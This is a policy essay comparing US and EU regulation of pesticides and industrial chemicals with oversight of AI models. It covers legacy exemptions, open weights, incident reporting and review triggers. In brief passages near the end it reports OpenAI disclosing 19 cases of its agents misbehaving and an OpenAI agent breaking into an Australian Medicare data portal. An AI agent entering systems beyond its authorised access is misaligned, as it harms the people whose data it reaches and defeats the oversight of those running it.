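But the bias can't explain much of why old industrial chemicals stayed on the market in the United States. Only about 15% of the notices for new chemicals included any health or safety test data, and EPA reviewed only about 20% of the notices in detail, so the barrier to new chemicals was low. Replacements also aren't always safer. In the 1990s, some California garages replaced chlorinated brake cleaners with products containing hexane, and mechanics developed the same kind of nerve damage as the shoe workers who had used hexane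 glue.

There is therefore fairly good evidence that compulsory tests discourage new products, but weaker evidence that this leaves people worse off. Nobody knows how many of the abandoned chemicals would have been safer than the ones they were meant to replace.

This bias toward existing products should be weaker for AI, because testing costs little compared with training a frontier model, and customers want the newest models anyway. It could still matter if new models come with strict filters and old ones don't. A programmer whose harmless requests keep getting refused may switch to an older model that nobody has tested properly.

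### The EU's extra two years for older models

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025. Under Article 111, developers of models already on the EU market before then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The 2026 amendment postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems but left this date unchanged. OpenAI released GPT-5 five days after the duties took effect, so they applied to it immediately, though the European Commission couldn't enforce them for another year. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, so it had until August 2027 to comply for that model.

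The rule resembles a version of REACH with a single deadline for all chemicals, because it doesn't put the most capable or most widely used models first. The Commission's guidelines also don't require developers to retrain an old model if that is impossible, and they allow gaps in its training data records if filling them would be too burdensome, as long as the developer explains why.

A model that runs only on its developer's servers may be on sale for less than two years. Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and retired it 16 months later. If use of exempt models halves every six months, about 6% of it will remain after two years. Chemicals stay on the market much longer. In 2006, about 62,000 of the 82,000 chemicals on the TSCA inventory had been there from the start, although some were no longer made.

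A developer could prolong the exemption by continuing to improve an old model. Under the Commission's guidelines, further training by the original developer doesn't create a new model, so an updated version of a model from July 2025 apparently keeps the 2027 deadline.

### Old models with new tools

Regulators learn to ask more questions about a pesticide after it goes on the market. Ferguson and Gray describe how new data requirements could leave even recently registered pesticides with gaps in their data. Unlike a pesticide, an AI model can also become more dangerous after its release. Suppose a model completes 5% of a set of hacking tasks when its developer first tests it. Two years later, with better software tools and more time for each task, the same model completes 30%. A regulator who relied on the original test would greatly underestimate the danger.

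TSCA has a partial remedy for a similar problem. A company's estimates of how much of a chemical it will sell, and for what uses, can change a lot after EPA's review, and the company doesn't normally have to report this. But EPA can issue a rule requiring companies to notify it before they put a chemical to a significant new use. By 2006 it had done so for 173 existing chemicals. An AI law could likewise end a model's exemption when its developer connects it to new tools or lets it work for much longer without supervision. This would work for models on the developer's own servers, but not for published weights, because the developer doesn't know what other people do with them.

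### Weights that nobody can recall

Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. Training the model took an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations (6 × 405 billion parameters × about 15.6 trillion tokens), nearly four times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. If Meta doesn't comply with the EU's rules by August 2027, the European Commission can fine it or restrict the model's sale, but can't retrieve copies people have already downloaded.

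Old pesticides are easier to remove from use than published model weights. EPA sometimes lets people sell and use existing stocks of a cancelled pesticide, according to the National Agricultural Law Center, but those stocks eventually run out. Published weights are more like asbestos in old buildings, which stays there until somebody removes it, but they are even harder to get rid of because anyone can copy them at almost no cost.

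The best open-weight models are also only months behind the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Sebastian Raschka, December 2026) put the gap at about three months for the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro and about six for the best American open-weight model. Epoch AI found a gap of six to seven months in hacking ability (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, October 2026). If that gap holds, people will be able to download a model about as good at hacking as GPT-6 Astra by March or April 2027, before the EU's deadline for models released before August 2025.

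How long an old model stays dangerous depends partly on the type of harm. A model that can only exploit software flaws known in 2024 becomes less useful to criminals as companies fix those flaws and people update their computers. But a model that can help someone make a known virus may be about as dangerous in five years, even if much better models exist by then, because people's vulnerability to viruses doesn't get fixed in the same way.

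### Which approach suits AI?

REACH's staged deadlines suit AI best. Companies know the date in advance and have to produce the evidence themselves, and the regulator doesn't have to prove that a product is dangerous before the deadline takes effect. Re-registration under FIFRA was more thorough, but it took 36 years from the first order to the last decision on an ingredient. Most closed models under review would go out of use within a tenth of that time. TSCA's open-ended exemption might do little harm for a closed model that its developer is about to retire, but it would be a bad rule for models that are getting new tools or have public weights.

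The deadlines would have to be much shorter than REACH's, and the order should depend on ability and access. It would also help to borrow FIFRA's early demand that companies either commit to the missing studies or drop the product. For models already in use when a law takes effect, a schedule might look like this:

| Older model | What the developer must do | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Closed, and due to retire within six months | Commit to a retirement date and add no new tools | 1 month |
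| Closed, and among the most capable or most widely used | Run the full tests with current tools | 3 months |
| Any other closed model | Run quick tests with current tools, then full tests if the results are worrying | 9 months |
| Published weights, if the model is among the most capable | Run the full tests with current tools and further training | 3 months |

The regulator would also need to check a random sample of the results in detail, or developers might file dossiers as poor as many of those filed under REACH. If a model with published weights did badly in the tests, the regulator could order websites to stop hosting it, and hospitals and software companies would learn what to prepare for. The regulator couldn't undo the release, so any new open-weight model should go through the full tests before its developer publishes the weights.

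## How approvals are reopened

After a pesticide goes on sale, companies sometimes learn things that contradict the studies that got it approved. Chemical laws therefore require companies to report adverse findings, and let regulators order new studies, repeat their reviews and take products off the market. The weedkiller DCPA, sold as Dacthal, went through nearly all of these steps. It went on sale in 1958 for use on crops such as onions and broccoli. EPA cleared it again in 1998, under the re-registration programme for old pesticides, then stopped all sales and use in 2024 because of the danger to unborn babies.

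### The duty to report bad news

For as long as a company holds a pesticide's registration, section 6(a)(2) of FIFRA requires it to tell EPA about any new facts it learns about the pesticide's unreasonable adverse effects. EPA's rules give the company 15 days to report a human death and generally 30 days to report a study with worrying results. Companies can report minor complaints, such as a rash, as quarterly totals. In July 2023 EPA put ten years of incident reports online, according to EPA's *FY 2025 Pesticide Registration Improvement Act (PRIA) Annual Report* (2026). EPA adds new reports every month, and anyone can sort them by product, date, severity or county.

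Section 8(e) of TSCA, the similar rule for industrial chemicals, applies when information reasonably supports the conclusion that a chemical poses a substantial risk. Both laws cover laboratory findings as well as accidents, so a company may have to report a danger before it has hurt anyone. But the company is the first to judge whether a finding is serious enough to report.

DuPont used PFOA, one of the PFAS chemicals, to make Teflon at a plant in West Virginia. In 1981 its supplier, 3M, told DuPont that the offspring of exposed rats seemed to have eye defects. DuPont tested the blood of pregnant workers and recent mothers and found that PFOA could pass from a mother to her unborn child. By 1991 it also knew that the PFOA in a nearby public water supply exceeded its own guideline for safe exposure. DuPont reported neither finding, and EPA learned of them in 2001 from the lawyer Rob Bilott.

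EPA brought a case against DuPont in 2004. DuPont argued that it had no duty to report the information, and settled in December 2005 without admitting a violation. It paid a $10.25 million penalty, the largest EPA had ever obtained in an administrative case, and agreed to spend $6.25 million on environmental projects. The $16.5 million total was about three days of DuPont's profit that year. In 2017 DuPont and a company it had spun off paid about $671 million, roughly 40 times as much, to settle private lawsuits from people who had drunk the water.

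Like DuPont, other companies withheld findings. In the early 1990s EPA offered to cap the penalties of companies that disclosed them, and it received more than 10,000 studies and reports.

### A thyroid study six years late

If nobody has done the relevant study yet, EPA can demand it with a data call-in, which lists the required studies and their due dates. The registrant has 90 days to reply. It can agree to do the work, share the cost with other companies, argue that the study is unnecessary, or give up the registration. EPA can send a call-in whenever a new question comes up. In November 2025, for example, it decided to ask the makers of paraquat for more data on whether the weedkiller evaporates from treated fields, according to slides by Messina (2025), the director of EPA's pesticide office.

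EPA began its regular review of DCPA in 2011. In January 2013 it sent AMVAC, the only manufacturer, a call-in for more than 20 studies, all due by January 2016. The most important was a thyroid study, in which laboratory staff dose pregnant rats and measure thyroid hormones in the mothers, fetuses and newborn pups. Earlier studies had shown that DCPA affected the thyroids of adult rats, and a fetus needs thyroid hormone for its brain to develop normally.

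AMVAC submitted some studies, several of them inadequate, but not the thyroid study. EPA waited until April 2022, more than six years after the due date, to give notice that it intended to suspend AMVAC's registration for the concentrated DCPA used in its products. EPA received the thyroid study that August.

AMVAC contested the suspension over the other missing studies. In such cases FIFRA calls for a decision within 75 days of a company's request for a hearing, but the suspension came in August 2023, 16 months after EPA's notice. By then EPA had analysed the thyroid study and, in May 2023, reported that some pregnant women handling DCPA could receive 4 to 20 times the exposure it considered safe for a fetus. The labels allowed workers to return to a field after 12 hours, but for many crops and tasks the exposure stayed too high for 25 days or more.

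EPA had suspended the registration only because data were missing, so it lifted the suspension in November 2023, when AMVAC supplied enough of them. AMVAC got its full registration back six months after EPA had found the product dangerous.

### Cancelling or suspending a pesticide

To remove a pesticide because it is dangerous, EPA normally issues a notice that it intends to cancel the registration. Under the *Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act*, the agency must first consider the effect on farm production and food prices, and usually must consult the Secretary of Agriculture. The cancellation takes effect after 30 days unless the company fixes the problem or someone the cancellation would harm asks for a hearing.

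Under EPA's rules, the agency must first present a case for cancellation at the hearing, but the company has the final burden of persuasion. If the evidence is evenly balanced, the company should lose. This puts EPA in a much better position than TSCA does.

But the company can normally keep selling the product until the hearing ends. Hornstein reported in 1993 that formal hearings had averaged more than 1,000 days. A product that earns $10 million a year would earn about $27 million in that time, even if its maker was bound to lose. Hornstein found that the prospect of a long hearing also pushed EPA to compromise with companies. EPA had set up Special Review as a quicker procedure, but some reviews took more than ten years.

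EPA can suspend a pesticide in the meantime if it poses an "imminent hazard", meaning it would probably do unreasonable harm before a cancellation could be finished. The deadlines are much shorter than for cancellation. The company has five days to ask for a hearing, which must start within another five days unless both sides agree to wait. After the evidence has been presented, the presiding officer has ten days to make recommendations and the head of EPA has seven days to decide. In an emergency, EPA can suspend first and hold the hearing afterwards, but the order expires unless EPA issues a cancellation notice within 90 days.

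On 6 August 2024 EPA used this emergency power against DCPA, for the first time in almost 40 years. The thyroid study had shown changes in fetal thyroid hormones, which in people are associated with low birth weight and with lower IQ and poorer motor skills, sometimes for life. AMVAC gave up its remaining registrations that autumn instead of contesting the decision. PolicyRisk's *EPA Closes Pesticide Cases Involving Jojoba Oil and Calcium Lactate* (2025) reports that EPA has since closed the review because no DCPA registrations were left.

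Eleven and a half years passed between EPA's data call-in for DCPA and its emergency order. EPA allowed about three years for the studies, AMVAC submitted the decisive one six and a half years late, and EPA took another two years to act on it. EPA could have shortened the longest delay, AMVAC's, by threatening suspension in 2016. The EU had refused in 2009 to keep DCPA on its list of approved substances.

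### The 15-year reviews

EPA does its 15-year reviews even if nobody has reported a problem. It publishes a work plan, calls in missing data, drafts a risk assessment and proposes a decision, with several rounds of public comment. *EPA Announces the Availability of the Final 4-CPA Registration Review Decision* (Aidala, 2026) describes an easy case, 4-CPA, a chemical that restricts root growth in sprouting mung beans. EPA found no risks from the registered products and finished the case on 28 September 2026.

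By September 2025, EPA had reviewed and reached at least an interim decision on 394 conventional pesticides, and 357 of them (91%) needed new measures to reduce the risk. These measures can be as modest as a clearer label, so the figure doesn't show how many pesticides were seriously dangerous. But EPA had approved all of these products before, so it is good evidence that reviewing past approvals is worthwhile. The measures were fully in place for only 77 pesticides, however.

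EPA is also far behind. It was supposed to finish the first 726 cases by October 2022, but Mondaq reports that it had made final decisions on 151 and interim decisions on another 431. An interim decision can put new restrictions on a product but leave out whole subjects, such as endangered species. Congress moved the deadline to 1 October 2026, and by then other cases had fallen due, bringing the total to 799. A year before the new deadline, EPA had made at least interim decisions on 639 of them (80%). Only 98 of the 477 conventional pesticides had a final decision in December 2025.

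The number of cases with at least an interim decision rose by 57 in the three years after the first deadline, or 19 a year. At that rate the remaining 160 would take more than eight years. In an April 2026 letter, Center for Biological Diversity's *Oppose Farm Bill Section 10204’s 5-year Extension of Pesticide Registration Review Deadlines* (2026), about 30 advocacy groups predicted that EPA would almost certainly miss the deadline. They blamed a fall in the pesticide office's staff from about 900 in 2005 to 520. The same staff also completed about 12,000 other decisions in fiscal 2025, mostly on new products and label changes that companies were waiting for.

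CropLife America, the pesticide makers' trade group, also wanted more time, according to its *2026 Policy Priorities* (2026). On 6 December 2026, two months after the deadline, leaders of the agriculture committees in Congress released the agreed text of a farm bill. The bill would delay the reviews to 2031, according to *The Farm Bill Deal Is Still a Chemical Industry Wish List* (2026), a Common Dreams opinion piece against it. Congress had until 11 December to pass the bill as part of a funding package, according to Cameron's *Long-Awaited Farm Bill Deals Multiple Blows to China* (2026).

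A pesticide stays on the market if EPA misses its review deadline, as the agency confirmed in 2022. EPA can still act on urgent risks before a review is finished. The advocacy groups want Congress to require at least 100 reviews a year, starting with pesticides that other countries have banned. If EPA fell short, the deadline would go back to 2026. That would make it easier to sue EPA but wouldn't provide staff for the reviews. Automatically suspending every pesticide whose review is late would be unfair to companies that had submitted all their data on time.

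### A seven-year wait for an answer

Anyone can petition EPA to reopen a decision, but EPA can be just as slow to answer. On 4 May 2020 NRDC asked it to revoke the food residue limits for five neonicotinoid insecticides, including clothianidin, the one with the overdue bee study. Without a limit for an insecticide, growers can't legally sell food containing any residue of it.

In October 2025, NRDC went to court over the delay. EPA's proposed settlement of August 2026 would give the agency until 30 April 2027 to decide, almost exactly seven years after the petition, without requiring a particular decision. Fehir and Collins (2026), in *EPA Seeks Comment on Draft Settlement Agreement Resolving Unreasonable Delay Claim*, think EPA is unlikely to revoke all the limits. They note that the debate about these insecticides has mostly concerned bees. The petition is about food residues, so it could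 succeed only on evidence about people's diets.

Other petitioners have had to sue. In April, Environmental Working Group (2026) asked a court to make EPA answer its petition about glyphosate on oats. The group had waited more than seven years, and complained that EPA had put the question off until the agency's regular review of glyphosate.

### Approvals that expire

In the EU, approval of a pesticide's active substance expires. A first approval normally lasts up to 10 years and a renewal up to 15. To renew, the company has to apply about three years before the approval expires and update its evidence. If it doesn't, the approval lapses, so the company has an incentive that AMVAC lacked to deliver studies on time.

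If the authorities are late through no fault of the company, however, the European Commission has to extend the approval until they can decide. These extensions became routine. The fungicide boscalid's approval was originally due to end in July 2018, and the Commission was still extending it years later. In February 2025 the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission may not grant extensions automatically and has to check in each case whether the company contributed to the delay.

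In December 2025 the Commission proposed to remove the end date from approvals of most substances. It would choose which substances to reassess in light of new science, and keep fixed terms for certain groups, such as substances that regulators hope to replace with safer ones. The proposal, which needed the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states, was meant to free staff from routine renewals so they could concentrate on the substances of most concern.

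That is a reasonable aim, since a long study of a low-risk substance such as mung bean sprouts has little benefit. But the American reviews found something to fix in most conventional pesticides, including many that no new study had drawn attention to. If regulators need new evidence before they reopen a case, companies have less reason to produce it, which is much the same problem TSCA had in 1976.

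### What AI developers report

AI developers review their own products much more often. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months covering all its public models and the riskiest internal ones. It must publish a separate analysis if it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose main risks it has already analysed in public. It must also publish one within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones. Each report also reviews how Anthropic's safeguards have changed and whether its decisions since the last report still seem reasonable.

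This timetable is much better than EPA's, but the company judges itself. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about the model. The policy requires outside review only in limited cases, mainly when a model could automate AI research and the public version of the report leaves out important information.

The laws on AI mostly require reports of particular incidents. The deadlines are short compared with those for chemicals.

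| Rule | What the company must report | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| FIFRA | A human death | 15 days |
| FIFRA | A study with worrying results | 30 days |
| TSCA | Information pointing to a substantial risk | "Immediately", usually taken as 30 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU Code of Practice | A serious cybersecurity breach, such as theft of model weights | 5 days |
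| EU Code of Practice | A death | 10 days |
| California's SB 53 | A critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act | A safety incident | 72 hours |

But the state laws' incident rules are narrower than FIFRA's in how they treat new evidence of danger that hasn't yet led to harm. Suppose a developer discovers after releasing a model that it can break into twice as many systems as its tests had suggested, because somebody has built better tools for it. If nobody has been hurt and nothing has been stolen, this wouldn't normally count as a critical safety incident under SB 53. DuPont's blood tests were a similar finding, and TSCA gave EPA a basis for penalizing the company for not reporting them. Under the EU Code, the developer would have to update its report to the AI Office if the discovery seriously undermined the case for considering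 the model safe enough.

Developers also publish some incidents they might not have to report. OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by 16 October 2026, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026). OpenAI has been more open than DuPont was, but outsiders can't tell how many cases it left out or compare it with developers that publish nothing. Pesticide registrants, by contrast, all have to report to EPA, which puts the results in one place.

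A voluntary system can also be slow. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the Australian government didn't hear about it until September (*Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, Information Age, November 2026). California's definition doesn't clearly cover a case like this, because most of it concerns death, injury or the risk of a catastrophe.

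### Calendar, events or capability?

DCPA was on sale for 66 years, so a 15-year review would come a little under a quarter of the way through that period. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lasted 16 months. The same fraction of that is about three and a half months, so Anthropic's interval of three to six months is about right by this measure. However, new models can arrive sooner than that. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra eight weeks after the general release of GPT-5.6.

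The main advantage of reviewing approvals on a fixed schedule is that nobody has to notice a problem first. But scheduled reviews waste effort if little has changed and are too slow if a lot has. For example, if the length of cyber tasks that models can finish alone doubles every four months, it nearly triples between reviews six months apart.

Events can prompt a much quicker response. In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models three days after their release. But incident reports would probably never have exposed the danger of DCPA, because a woman who weeded onions while pregnant could not have connected the work with her child's slightly lower IQ years later. Incident reports would probably also miss an AI model's hidden ability to help make a weapon.

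Measured capability gains are a better main trigger, because they can reveal a danger before anyone is hurt. Each month, developers could run quick tests on every major model, including older models still on sale, with the best tools then available. They would compare the results with those from the last full review, as under Anthropic's old policy. The regulator should set how large a gain requires a new review; otherwise, a developer can decide for itself what "significantly more capable" means.

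Quick tests will miss some dangers, so regularly scheduled full reviews are still useful. Suppose a model on sale gains a dangerous ability at some random time. With only a full review every six months, the ability would go unnoticed for three months on average. Adding a monthly quick test that catches 80% of such abilities and always misses the other 20% would cut the average to one month (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 3). With only the monthly test, nobody would find the other 20% until something went wrong.

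A capability test also won't show that a filter has stopped working. If somebody finds a reliable way around a model's safeguards, exposure rises even though the model's abilities haven't changed. So incidents and newly discovered bypasses should be able to trigger a review at any time.

The regulator would need enough staff to read all this. Twelve developers each filing a report every three to six months would produce 24 to 48 reports a year, while EPA has been adding 19 pesticide cases a year to its total. AI reports might be quicker to check, since evaluators can rerun automated tests in hours, but staff would still have to read each one.

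Whoever causes a delay should also face a penalty. If a developer's report is late, the regulator could limit the model to vetted customers until it arrives. If the regulator is late, the model could stay on general sale, but the regulator should have to explain the delay in public. When a late report arrives, the restriction should stay until the regulator has dealt with any danger the report reveals, which didn't happen with AMVAC's thyroid study.
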